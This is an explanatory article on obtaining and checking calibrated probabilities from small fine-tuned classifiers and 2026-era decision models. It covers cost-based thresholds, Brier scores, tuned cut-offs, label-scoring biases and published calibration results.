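# Calibrated probabilities from small fine-tuned classifiers: training, Brier scores and common failures

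## Calibrated probabilities and small classifiers

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of options, such as a message to a department or a loan to "repaid" or "defaulted". Many classifiers also give each option a number between 0 and 1. These numbers are calibrated probabilities if they match observed frequencies, so that options given 0.7 turn out to be correct about 70% of the time. Meteorologists and statisticians developed much of the theory in the twentieth century while evaluating weather forecasts, and it applies to language models with little change.

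Small language models are a common choice for this work. They have roughly 100 million to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), few enough for the model to run on one machine. A developer usually takes a model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on labelled examples of a single task.

A company might use a classifier to sort each customer message into one of four categories: refunds, technical faults, account access problems, and threats of harm to the customer or someone else. Very few messages contain threats, but missing one does far more harm than sending a refund request to the wrong desk.

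### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per option, called a logit. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative, and the option with the highest logit ranks first. To turn K logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to 1. With two options, the formula reduces to the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−h)), where h is the difference between the two logits.

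Here are invented logits for two messages. Message A reads "You charged me twice and now I can't log in", and message B reads "Please refund the duplicate charge".

| Option | Logit, A | Probability, A | Logit, B | Probability, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 2.0 | 52% | 6.0 | 98% |
| Account access | 1.6 | 35% | 1.6 | 1% |
| Technical fault | 0.5 | 12% | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| Threat of harm | −2.0 | 1% | −2.0 | 0.03% |

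A classifier that returns only a label gives "refund" for both messages. One that returns a ranked list (a top-k list if it includes only the k highest options) also gives the same output for both, because the four options are in the same order. Only the probability vector, the full set of four numbers, distinguishes the message that clearly belongs with refunds from the one that could equally well go to the account team. Whether this distinction is useful depends on the consequences of the company's mistakes.

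Softmax scores always look like probabilities, even when they are not calibrated. Doubling every logit for message A leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the score for refund from 52% to 67%. The softmax formula gives no reason to prefer either figure, so choosing between them requires a comparison with the true answers. The scores also depend on which options are listed. A message about a job vacancy fits none of the four options, but softmax still divides 100% among them. NOT JEV's *Decision model in your browser*, a demonstration that runs small open models on the visitor's computer, warns that its scores are a softmax over the displayed options only and are not calibrated confidence.

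### What calibration means

A weather forecaster is calibrated at 70% if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days given a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so a single day can't show whether a forecast was right. Likewise, message A alone can't show whether 52% was the correct probability for refund. Checking that requires collecting a few hundred messages that received about 52% and counting how many were actually refund requests.

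For a question with two possible answers, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, call a classifier f calibrated if P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p for every value p that f can produce. Here X is the input and Y is 1 when the answer is yes. With more than two options, the definition comes in three strengths, depending on which of the stated probabilities have to match the frequencies.

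The first concerns the top option only. Among the cases where the highest-ranked option has probability c, that option is right in a share c of them:

P(top option is right | its probability is c) = c

The classifier's confidence is the probability it gives its top option, so this version of calibration requires confidence to match accuracy. A classifier can meet this requirement even when its probabilities for individual options are badly wrong. Suppose it gives its top option 80% on each of 1,000 messages, and the top option is refund for 900 of them and threat of harm for the other 100. If 756 of the refund predictions and 44 of the threat predictions are correct, its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its confidence. But only 44% of the messages it gave an 80% probability of being a threat are threats. The overall accuracy still matches because the classifier is slightly underconfident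 about refunds, where 84% of its predictions are correct.

Calibration of each option separately rules this out. For every option k and every probability q,

P(the answer is option k | pₖ = q) = q

This is the version that matters for rare and serious options. If the company wants a person to read any message with at least a 5% chance of being a threat, it relies on probabilities for an option that is rarely the most likely one. Checking the confidence of the top option doesn't show whether those probabilities are calibrated.

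Calibration of the whole vector is the strongest version, and it guarantees the other two. Among all the cases that receive the same vector (v₁, …, v_K), option k is right in a share vₖ, for every k at once:

P(the answer is option k | the vector is v) = vₖ

The gap between this and the option-by-option version is easiest to see with 300 ambiguous messages, none of them a threat.

| Probabilities given | Messages | True answers |
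|---|---|---|
| Refund 50%, technical fault 50% | 100 | 70 refund, 30 technical fault |
| Refund 50%, account access 50% | 100 | 30 refund, 70 account access |
| Technical fault 50%, account access 50% | 100 | 70 technical fault, 30 account access |

Refund gets a probability of 50% on 200 messages and is the correct option for 100 of them. The same is true of technical fault and account access, so each option is perfectly calibrated on its own. But each of the three probability vectors is wrong by 20 points, and anyone who looked at which two options were given 50% could do better than the classifier.

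Researchers mostly check the weaker versions of calibration, because a classifier almost never produces exactly the same probability vector twice, which leaves too few matching cases to count. They should still state which version they checked, because a classifier can pass the test for its top option and fail the test that a threat alert depends on.

### A calibrated classifier can be useless

Suppose that out of every 10,000 messages, 4,500 are about refunds, 3,000 are about technical faults, 2,400 are about account access and 100 contain threats. A program that ignores the text and gives every message the same vector, 45%, 30%, 24% and 1%, is perfectly calibrated in the strongest of the three senses, because it gives only one vector and those numbers are the true frequencies. But it always ranks refunds first, so it is right on 45% of messages and finds none of the threats. Mbacke and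 colleagues describe the same case with two options, where a constant classifier always outputs the overall frequency of "yes", known as the base rate.

A classifier can also be accurate without being calibrated. If it ranks the correct option first on every message but gives it a probability of only 60% each time, its probabilities are 40 points too low. Overconfidence is more dangerous. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of messages but reports 99% confidence on nearly all of them. A company that trusts the 99% will expect one mistake per hundred messages and get ten.

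The constant program doesn't separate messages from one another. A useful classifier gives high probabilities to some messages and low ones to others, for good reason, and its probabilities still match the observed frequencies. Calibration alone therefore can't rank two classifiers, and neither can accuracy if someone means to use the probabilities. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between probabilities and outcomes, reflects both calibration and separation.

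### Small classifiers in late 2026

A developer who wanted a message sorter at the end of 2026 had three main kinds of small model to choose from.

The oldest kind is the fine-tuned encoder. An encoder reads the whole text at once and condenses it into a list of numbers, and a small added layer, the classification head, turns that list into one logit per option. A well-known example is ModernBERT, which Answer.AI, LightOn and their collaborators released in December 2024. Its base version has 149 million parameters and its large version has 395 million. The classification head has a fixed number of outputs, so if the company adds a fifth option, "cancel my contract", it has to collect labelled examples and train again.

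A small generative model can do the same job. It normally predicts the next piece of text from a vocabulary of many thousands. The developer replaces that output layer with a classification head of four outputs and fine-tunes the model on labelled messages. The result works like a fine-tuned encoder, but the base model is usually larger and was trained on more text. The developer can also leave the model unchanged and read the probabilities it assigns to the names of the options.

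The third kind, the decision model, takes a text, a question and a list of permitted answers, and returns only a probability for each answer. The list can change between requests without retraining.

Ollama (2026), whose software runs models on a user's own machine, gives an example similar to the message sorter. A customer complains about a double charge, and the question is which team should handle it. The probabilities returned are 98.5% for billing, 1.2% for technical and 0.3% for other. For a second question, about urgency, they are 38% for routine, 43% for soon and 19% for urgent.

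Each of these two answers also has a "confidence" field, with the values 0.922 and 0.046. Both values match 1 − H/H_max, where H is the entropy of the vector (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread) and H_max is the largest entropy possible with three options. Neither is the probability of the top option, so a developer who read 0.046 as "5% likely to be right" would be far off, since the model put 43% on its first choice.

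### The arrival of decision models

The category emerged within about two months. On 14 September 2026 the start-up TypeSafe released Jev in early access. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) describes it as a model for fast, structured decisions inside software that replies in 70 to 500 milliseconds and gives calibrated probabilities with every answer. By 29 September Ollama was offering three smaller models through an interface based on Jev's: the open-source Nimble, from Bespoke Labs, with 9 billion parameters, and two experimental models from Together AI, with 4 billion and 0.8 billion. Strands Decider 2B followed on 1 October. *Introducing Strands Decider 2B* (de Paula, 2026) describes it as a small open-source model for local development and experiment.

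The large companies followed, starting with OpenAI, which released its Decisions service on 6 October. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, found it very similar in shape to Jev, with the same three question types: yes or no, a choice from a list, and a score. It became generally available on 22 October, according to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026). Microsoft-Decision-1 appeared on 9 October, and Microsoft (2026) introduced version 1.1 on 18 November. Google followed on 11 November with Gemini Decision, which Choi and Yu (2026), in *Gemini Decisions API*, say offers "fast, calibrated multimodal decisions".

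*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò et al., 2026) points out that the class is defined by an interface rather than a particular mechanism, so systems that share the name may work differently. The makers of the closed systems have not documented how those systems compute probabilities. Such a system may only read off the probabilities that an ordinary language model gives to the listed labels, which researchers had been doing by hand for years.

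It is unknown whether all decision models are small, because not all makers disclose their models' sizes. *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Srivastava, 2026) names Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the starting point. OpenAI says that it built Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, one of its general-purpose models, but doesn't give a parameter count.

Piccolo and colleagues tested how much the new format adds. They had Jev, OpenAI Decisions and Strands Decider 2B sort social-media posts in five languages into joy, sadness, anger or fear, using 10 datasets and no task-specific training. For comparison, they ran two general language models and two encoders they had fine-tuned on labelled posts. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four emotions. An F1 score is high when a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms, and one point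 is a hundredth of the scale.

The best three untrained systems (Jev, OpenAI Decisions and plain GPT-6 Luna) scored about one point below an encoder fine-tuned on the same dataset. The test sets were too small to rule out a gap of 4 to 5 points, and on individual datasets either approach won by as much as 22 points. Against encoders fine-tuned on a different dataset, the three systems led by 8 to 15 points. So a company with no labelled messages has a good reason to start with a decision model or a general one. The case for fine-tuning is stronger with a large labelled set, since fine-tuning won by a wide margin only on the largest of the ten datasets.

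Two pairs of models in the study share a base model, which helps separate the effects of the decision format from those of training. OpenAI Decisions matched GPT-6 Luna in quality with a fifth of the median response time. Strands Decider 2B beat Qwen3.5-2B, a general model built on the same base, by ten points, and Piccolo and colleagues attribute the lead to its training, not the decision format. On this evidence, the format gives faster responses and a ready-made probability vector but does not improve the answers.

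Those scores don't measure calibration, because macro-F1 depends only on the chosen label. TypeSafe, Microsoft and Google all advertise calibrated output, but "calibrated" can mean something weaker than the definitions above. Almeida explains it for Jev as "higher confidence means higher accuracy". A model that is right on 60% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence, and on 80% of those where it reports 99%, meets that description but is badly overconfident at both levels. The company with the four options needs a set of its own messages with known answers to test whether the model it bought meets the stricter definitions.

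## Deciding whether you need probabilities or only labels

Checking calibration takes more labelled messages than checking accuracy, but a company can skip it if every mistake is equally bad. Choosing option i is wrong with probability 1 − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that option i is correct, so the best policy is always to choose the option with the highest pᵢ. A classifier that returns only that label is enough.

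A ranking is enough when staff can handle a fixed number of cases and want the most important ones first. Zinner (2026), in *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)*, tested rankings of 220 news stories, 79 of which a newsletter's earlier process had marked as important. Perplexity's decision model placed 56 of the 79 in the top half of its ranking and Jev placed 49, while a random order would place about 40. Two scores that the newsletter already used placed 57 and 64, so Zinner saw no reason to replace them. These counts depend only on the order of the stories, so it didn't matter whether the scores were calibrated.

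The message sorter meets neither condition, because some of its mistakes are worse than others and the number of threats varies from day to day. The company has to decide about each message separately.

### What a ranked list leaves out

Here are a classifier's probabilities for two new messages.

| Option | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Technical fault | 0.06 | 0.25 |
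| Threat of harm | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Account access | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The top-3 list is the same for both: refund, technical fault, threat of harm. Now suppose that missing a threat is 20 times as bad for the company as escalating a harmless message (passing it to a person). Let p be the probability that a message is a threat. Escalating is needless with probability 1 − p, and not escalating misses a threat with probability p. Escalating therefore has the lower expected loss when 1 − p < 20p, or p > 1/21 (about 0.048).

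| | p(harm) | Expected cost of escalating | Expected cost of not escalating | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.60 | Don't escalate |
| Output B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4.00 | Escalate |

A rule that uses only the list has to treat the two messages alike. On average, escalating both costs 1.77, escalating neither costs 4.60, and using the probabilities to decide costs 1.40.

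The same comparison works for any two costs. If c_alarm is the cost of a needless escalation and c_miss the cost of a missed threat, escalating is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_alarm < p × c_miss. The threshold is therefore

t = c_alarm / (c_alarm + c_miss)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 0.5 when they are equal and about 0.01 when a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. If the right action also has a cost (a person still spends time on a real threat), each cost in the formula should be how much more the mistake costs than the right action on the same message.

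### What overconfidence costs

The threshold works only if the stated probabilities are close to the true ones. Suppose the classifier gives a group of messages a 0.02 probability of being threats, but 10% of them are. Since 0.02 is below 0.048, the company doesn't escalate them. It expects to lose 0.40 per message on average but loses 2.00, when escalating would have cost 0.90.

Some errors in a classifier's probabilities don't change the decision. A classifier that gives 0.20 where the true rate is 0.60 is badly wrong, but the company escalates in either case. An error matters only when the stated and true probabilities fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold. The threshold depends on the costs, so an error that is harmless for one company can be expensive for another. The Brier score in effect averages the losses over all possible cost ratios.

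Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, ran Jev on a public dataset of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 kinds. Jev's answers were right 97.5% of the time when its confidence was 1.0, but only 44% of the time when it was between 0.6 and 0.7. A bank that automated only the answers at 1.0 would get roughly the accuracy it expected. If it also automated the answers between 0.6 and 0.7, it would expect about a third of them to be wrong, but more than half would be.

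A case in Eisele (2026), *LangChain4j Decision Models*, shows how such an error gets through. Eisele used a small local model to check refunds before a program carried them out, and set the program to accept any proposal that scored above 0.90. By the cost formula, that cut-off suits a business for which a wrong refund is nine times as bad as a needless refusal. The test request was for 19 cents, and the model gave a proposed refund of €19 a score of 0.936. The refund was clearly wrong, at 100 times the amount requested, but one case can't prove overconfidence, since even a calibrated model is wrong on about 6% of the cases it scores at 0.936.

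### Other uses for the probabilities

A classifier can also be set up to refer uncertain messages to a person. If sending a message to the wrong desk costs 5 and having a person read it costs 1, the company should sort automatically only when 5 × (1 − p) < 1, where p is now the probability of the top option, so p has to exceed 0.8. Leaving threats aside, the message with output A is sorted automatically because its top probability is 0.90, and the one with output B goes to a person.

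Costs change too. If the company decides that a missed threat costs 50 instead of 20, the threshold drops to 1/51, or about 0.02. The company should now escalate output A, because ignoring it would cost 1.50 on average, compared with 0.97 for escalating it. The company can change the threshold without retraining the classifier.

Probabilities also give better estimates of how many messages belong to each class. For 1,000 messages like A and 1,000 like B, adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of 1,400 refund requests and 230 threats. Counting the top labels gives 2,000 refund requests and no threats, which would be a poor basis for staffing the team that handles threats.

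Two sources of evidence are easier to combine as probabilities than as labels, which can be combined only by voting. Suppose someone has complained before about the sender of message A, and such complaints are ten times as common among people who send threats as among other customers. The odds of a threat then rise from 3:97 to 30:97, and the probability from 0.03 to about 0.24. This assumes that complaints and wording are unrelated once we know whether the message is a threat.

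The blog post *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024) cites a demonstration by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez that calibrated predictions may not be enough for a person with information the classifier lacks to find the best policy. In the example, 0.03 is an average over senders with and without earlier complaints. Even if that average is exactly right, a clerk who knows about this sender's earlier complaint can't tell from it how much higher this sender's risk is.

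### Why top-k accuracy misses bad probabilities

Top-k accuracy is the share of messages whose true option is among the k highest-ranked. It depends only on the order of the options. Replacing output B with 0.97, 0.02, 0.007 and 0.003 leaves top-k accuracy unchanged for every k, but it cuts the probability of a threat from 0.20 to 0.007, so the company no longer escalates. A high top-k accuracy is also very easy to get when there are few options. The constant program, which gives every message the overall frequencies, has a top-3 accuracy of 99% even though its top three never include a threat.

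Recalibrating a classifier by dividing all its logits by one fitted number can't change its accuracy, as scikit-learn's guide *Probability calibration* points out.

In *Beyond Ranking*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared Jev's probabilities that passages were relevant to search queries with the judgments of human assessors. Only 66% of the passages that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant. A two-parameter correction, fitted on 2,257 earlier judgments, reduced the Brier score from 0.213 to 0.147 (lower is better). The correction didn't change the order of the passages, so no measure based on ranking could have detected the error or the improvement.

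Truncated output causes a related problem. Many services for general language models return probabilities for only a few of the most likely next tokens, the pieces of text from which a model builds its answer. Suppose a service returns only the two highest values, and neither is for a threat. For output A these are 0.90 and 0.06, which leaves 0.04 for everything else. The probability of a threat is therefore below the threshold of 0.048, and the company can decide not to escalate. For output B the values are 0.50 and 0.25, so the probability of a threat could be anywhere from 0 to 0.25. The company can't decide, because that range includes the threshold. A developer who rescales B's two values to sum to 1 gets 67% and 33%, and sets the probability of a threat to zero without noticing.

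Even a complete list can contain false zeros. Jev gives its probabilities to two decimals, and Zhuang and colleagues found that it returned exactly 0 or 1 for 1,006 of 2,786 passages. The human assessors disagreed with 158 of those answers, or 16%. Rounding could account for about ten of the disagreements. A false zero is especially harmful under a cost rule, because the company will never escalate a message with a probability of zero, however expensive a miss would be.

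### The case for a tuned cut-off

A developer with labelled messages and fixed penalties for each kind of error may not need calibrated probabilities. They can run the classifier on those messages, try many cut-offs on its score for "threat of harm", add up 20 for each missed threat and 1 for each needless escalation, and keep the cut-off with the lowest total. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* covers this kind of adjustment. If the classifier gives 0.02 where the true rate is 0.10, the best cut-off is simply below 0.02.

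This works because a cut-off only divides the messages into those above it and those below. Stretching or squeezing the scores moves the best cut-off but doesn't change which divisions are possible. The developer is in effect calibrating the classifier at a single point, by looking for the score at which about 1 message in 21 is a threat.

*How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a model scores every faulty case at 0.40 and every sound one at 0.10. These scores are far from calibrated, since all the cases at 0.40 are faulty, but a cut-off of 0.30 separates the two groups perfectly. The usual cut-off of 0.50 would miss every faulty case.

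Husain and Saha also tested six decision models on 100 logged conversations from an AI agent that handles apartment rentals. The task was to find conversations containing an error, such as a failed booking or a missed handover to a person. People had labelled each conversation as a pass or a fail. The models were Jev, Perplexity Decider, OpenAI Decisions, Cloudflare's Clef Flash, and Liquid's d1 and d1-ultra. They compared the default cut-off of 0.50 with one tuned to maximise each model's F1 score. For an automatic alert, they also wanted precision (the share of flagged conversations that contain an error) and recall (the share of errors that the model flags) of at least 80%.

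Perplexity Decider, d1-ultra and OpenAI Decisions could meet both minimums. Tuning the cut-off helped them less than it helped d1 and Clef Flash, which still fell short. The default cut-off can therefore waste much of what a model has learned, but no cut-off can make up for scores that separate good and bad cases poorly. The sample is also small, at 100 conversations. Even if half of them contained errors, a measured recall of 80% would be compatible with a true recall from about 67% to 89%. Husain and Saha treat calibration as a separate step that can make the scores more useful as estimates of confidence.

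Zinner found a similar mismatch between scores and the default cut-off. The study gave five decision models a rule and some incomplete information, and asked whether the information was sufficient to settle the question. Clef Flash was the best at ranking the answerable cases above the others, but it scored all 120 answerable cases below 0.5, so the default cut-off would have rejected every one. Zinner didn't try other cut-offs, so we don't know how many of these cases a lower one would have recovered.

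The best evidence for tuning comes from a second experiment by Zhuang and colleagues, who compared three ways of deciding how many passages to return for each search query. The first was a fixed top-10 list. The second was a cut-off tuned on queries from an earlier year. The third used recalibrated probabilities to estimate the F1 score of every possible list length and took the length k with the highest estimate:

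estimated F1 = 2 × (sum of the top k probabilities) / (k + sum of all the probabilities)

For Jev, F1 was 0.506 with the fixed list, 0.630 with the tuned cut-off and 0.638 with the probability rule. The probability rule did at least as well as the tuned cut-off for five of the seven models. It needed just as many labels, because the recalibration was fitted on the same human judgments used to tune the cut-off. When the goal is fixed and the labels exist, calibrated probabilities bring little or no gain over a tuned cut-off, though both do much better than a list of fixed length.

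### Where a tuned cut-off falls short

A developer has to tune the threshold for the right goal. Many people maximise F1, which implicitly fixes how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Zhuang and colleagues cite the result that, with calibrated probabilities, the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 that the classifier can reach. If the highest F1 is 0.80, the threshold is 0.40, which treats a miss as only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The company that considers a miss 20 times as bad would miss many threats at that threshold.

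If a change in costs affects all messages equally, the developer can retune the threshold in seconds using the saved scores and labels. Retuning is less useful when costs differ between messages. Wrongly approving a €2,000 refund is worse than wrongly approving a €5 one, so each refund needs its own threshold. The cost formula gives a threshold for every amount, while a single threshold tuned on past refunds suits only their average.

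Several options make tuning harder still. Suppose a message is 55% likely to be a refund request and 40% likely to be a technical fault, and that the remaining 5% costs the same at either desk. The technical desk forwards a stray refund request at a cost of 1, but the refund desk may pay out money for a technical fault, at a cost of 3. Sending the message to refunds costs 0.40 × 3 = 1.20 on average, and sending it to the technical desk costs 0.55 × 1 = 0.55. The cheaper desk is the one that ranks second. In general, the company should choose the action a with the lowest value of

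Σₖ pₖ × C(a, k)

where C(a, k) is the cost of action a when the true option is k. With four possible actions there are six pairs to compare, and the boundary for each pair can depend on all four probabilities. A single cut-off can't represent that, and tuning all the boundaries directly would take many more labels.

Labels are often the main constraint. In *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, Levin (2026) quotes OpenAI's guide, which tells developers to set thresholds with labelled examples from their own application. Levin notes that a company may already have these labels, for instance in a record of which team resolved each ticket, but should check that the record is correct and answers the same question as the model. The refund team may well have resolved a ticket that also contained a threat, so that record would be unsuitable for setting the threshold for threats.

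Rare options need the most labelling. *AI Evals*, a guide to testing AI products, recommends at least 50 passing and 50 failing examples for checking an automatic judge. If 1% of messages contain threats, finding 50 means reading about 5,000 randomly chosen messages. A developer who labels only 500 will find about five threats, and the cut-off will depend on the scores of one or two of them.

A cut-off on raw scores also has to be checked again whenever the model is replaced. ZeroEntropy, a company that makes ranking models for search, warns that the new model may use a slightly different scale, so that the old cut-off lets through a different share of cases. Changes in the incoming messages can have the same effect, and they can also make calibrated probabilities less accurate. Molas (2026) points out in *Jev can't be calibrated* that Jev gives the same probability for the same message to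 two companies whose customers differ, so its answers may be calibrated for one company and not for the other. Molas advises treating the outputs as scores and recalibrating them on each company's own labelled examples.

Recalibration can start with few labels, because you can fit a simple correction on messages of every kind. Islam reduced Jev's error by a third by fitting one number on 50 labelled messages. One number can correct overconfidence that all the options share, but not an error that affects only threats. The company still has to collect labelled threats to check the probabilities near 0.048.

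## Getting a probability for every option

Small models can produce a probability for each option in several ways. These methods differ in how much training they need and in what the probabilities mean without that training.

### A classification head

The classification head of a fine-tuned model computes the logits as z = Ws + b, where s is the vector (list of numbers) that the model produces for the message, W has one row of weights per option and b has one constant per option. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) added such heads to generative models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used the vector at the last position as s, because these models process text from left to right and only that vector reflects the whole message.

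Before training, the weights in W are random and the probabilities mean nothing. The head never receives the options' names and would learn equally well if refund were called "option 1", so neither a label's wording nor how common the word is in ordinary text can bias it. But the head does learn how common each option is in the training data. If a developer trains it on equal numbers of refund requests and threats, but only 1% of real messages contain threats, the classifier will give threats too much probability on real messages.

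A classification head outputs a probability for every option even when its training has failed. One model that Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained, Llama-3.2-1B, scored an F1 of 0.24 when sorting news stories into four categories, about what guessing would give. The same model reached 0.92 with twice as many trainable weights.

Softmax assumes that exactly one option is right. Message A ("You charged me twice and now I can't log in") arguably belongs to both refund and account access. When several options may be right, the developer can apply a sigmoid to each logit, which treats each option as a separate yes/no question, so the four probabilities don't have to sum to 1. Message A's logits of 2.0, 1.6, 0.5 and −2.0 would give 88% for refund, 83% for account access, 62% for technical fault and 12% for threat of harm.

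These figures are meaningful only if the developer also trained the head with sigmoids. Softmax training doesn't determine the overall level of the logits, because adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The same addition would push all four sigmoid outputs above 95%.

With a decision model, a developer can instead ask one yes/no question per option. This should take little extra time. Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that Jev evaluates its questions in parallel, and Choi and Yu advertise 1,000 questions in one pass for Gemini.

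### Scoring the label words

A generative model already gives a probability to every possible next token, so it can classify without a head. The developer writes a prompt containing the message and an instruction, then looks up how likely each label is to come next. For a label of several tokens, this is a product:

P(label | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The last step is to renormalise by dividing each label's probability by the total for all the listed labels. *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks* (Estienne, Vera and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure. If every label is a single token, the result is the same as a softmax over those tokens' logits.

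Without further training, the result reflects how likely certain words are to appear next in a text, which is related to but different from the probability that the message is a refund request.

Suppose a customer writes "Is the warehouse job still open?" and the prompt asks for the message's category without listing the options. Here are invented probabilities for the four labels.

| Label | Token probabilities | Product | Share | Average per token | Share |
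|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.004 | 0.0040 | 51% | 0.004 | 3% |
| Technical fault | 0.006 × 0.10 | 0.0006 | 8% | 0.024 | 17% |
| Account access | 0.010 × 0.30 | 0.0030 | 38% | 0.055 | 39% |
| Threat of harm | 0.0005 × 0.80 × 0.50 | 0.0002 | 3% | 0.058 | 41% |

The products add up to 0.0078, so the model has put more than 99% of its probability on text other than the four labels, such as "Recruitment" or "Job enquiry". After renormalising, the company sees 51% for refund, almost the same as for message A. Multiplying every product by 100 would raise the total to 0.78 but leave the four shares unchanged, so the company can't tell from the shares whether any of the labels fits.

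The last two columns show a common variation. Programs usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The sum tends to be higher for short labels, because each extra token adds a number no greater than 0. Some developers compensate by dividing the sum by the number of tokens, which gives an average log-probability.

In the example, averaging moves "threat of harm" from last place to first. "Threat" is very unlikely after this message, but "of" and "harm" are very likely once "threat" is there, so they raise the average. The averaged score is no longer the probability of any piece of text. Averaging is worth using only if it does better on labelled messages.

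### What biases label scores

Other names for an option take probability away from its label. After a clear refund request, a model might give 0.30 to "Refund", 0.25 to "Reimbursement" and 0.20 to "Billing", but only the 0.30 counts because "Refund" is the listed label. This puts an option with many common synonyms at a disadvantage against one with a single usual name. A low total for the listed labels can mean either that none of the options fits or that the model gives more probability to another name for one that does.

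Models also give some labels more probability regardless of the message, partly because those labels' words are more common. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, call this the label prior, and found that models favour "Yes" over "No" and earlier letters over later ones. To correct this, they average each label's probability over many unlabelled inputs, then divide the label's probability on a new input by that average raised to the power 0.75. In tests with 20 options, this raised accuracy by 1.5 points on bank customers' questions and by 0.7 points on newsgroup posts.

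The correction assumes that no option is much more common than the others, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it lowers accuracy when one is. It would badly distort the message sorter's probabilities, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier would average 45% for refund and 1% for threat of harm on the company's messages. Dividing by these averages would multiply the odds of threat of harm relative to refund by 45^0.75, or about 17.

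Yousefiramandi and Cooney provide indirect evidence that label wording also matters. They trained Mistral-7B to write a patent's category in three formats. F1 was 0.75 with single-letter codes, 0.79 with full names and 0.85 with a machine-readable list. They trained only one model per format. They also counted unreadable answers as wrong, so some of the difference may come from how the answers were read.

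AnyJev, the open-source program that Zhang and colleagues describe, avoids competing spellings by listing the options in the prompt as A, B, C and so on, and comparing only the probabilities of the letters. Each letter is one token, so the length of an option doesn't matter either. But the model's bias toward certain letters and positions now affects the result, and reversing a list of 20 options changed about a third of the answers.

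Zhang and colleagues call the total probability of the listed labels the "answer mass" and check it before they look at accuracy. A mistake in the prompt format for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, reduced the answer mass to 0.000, but the answers still looked plausible. On a yes/no task, SmolLM2-1.7B put only 41% of its probability on the two permitted answers.

However, a high answer mass doesn't show that the list of options is complete. A model told to reply with a letter may put 99% of its probability on the four letters even for the question about the warehouse job, which fits none of the options. Answer mass is a good test of the prompt format but a poor way to find such messages.

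### How good the untrained probabilities are

Estienne and colleagues tested label scoring on the instruction-following versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, with no extra training for the task. They divided each model's log loss (the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true option) by that of a baseline that ignores the text and always returns the overall frequency of each option. A result above 1 means the model did worse than the baseline. They also divided each model's error rate by that of always choosing the most common option.

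| Task | Options | Log loss, Llama | Log loss, Qwen | Errors, Llama | Errors, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| News stories (AG News) | 4 | 1.49 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Encyclopedia articles (DBPedia) | 14 | 2.01 | 2.22 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups) | 20 | 1.09 | 1.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Bank customers' questions (Banking77) | 77 | 2.24 | 3.62 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

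All the error figures are below 1, so the models always chose labels more accurately than the constant program, but their probabilities were worse than its probabilities in seven of the ten cases. On the encyclopedia articles, Qwen made 39% as many errors as the constant program but had more than twice its log loss. Using a larger model didn't reliably help, since Qwen, the larger of the two, had the higher log loss on the three tasks with the most options.

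These results look especially bad because they are measured in log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. On the Brier score, which has an upper limit, Llama was worse than the constant program only on Banking77. The prompts also made the task hard, because they named the options only for the film reviews, which had the best results. For Banking77, the model had to assign probability to exact names such as "Topping up by card" without having seen the list.

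Models can still be poorly calibrated when they are given a list of the options. Zhang and colleagues gave eleven models a list of 20 of the banking categories. The models chose correctly 67% of the time on average, but the average gap between their confidence and accuracy was 25 percentage points.

Tahir (2026), in *Build your own decision model*, found the same problem with Qwen3-1.7B on 1,221 common-sense questions, each with five listed answers. The model got 59% of them right. Its confidence was above 90% for 809 answers and averaged 98.6% across them, but only 70% of those answers were correct. When asked where you would most likely find a bat, it gave "cave" a probability of 99.8%, leaving almost nothing for "baseball game" or "sporting goods store".

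Part of the error comes from a fixed bias toward certain labels. Estienne and colleagues found that adding a fitted constant to each option's score improved the model's probabilities before fine-tuning much more than rescaling all the scores by one number. They got their best results by combining fine-tuning with recalibration.

### One marker per option

Some encoders take the options as part of the input, with a special marker token beside each one. The encoder processes the message and all the options together, so the vector at each marker reflects both the message and that option's text. A small layer turns each vector into one logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The layer is the same for every marker, so the list of options can change without retraining.

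Laya, an open model from Convai Innovations with 421 million parameters, is an example. It builds on ModernBERT-large.

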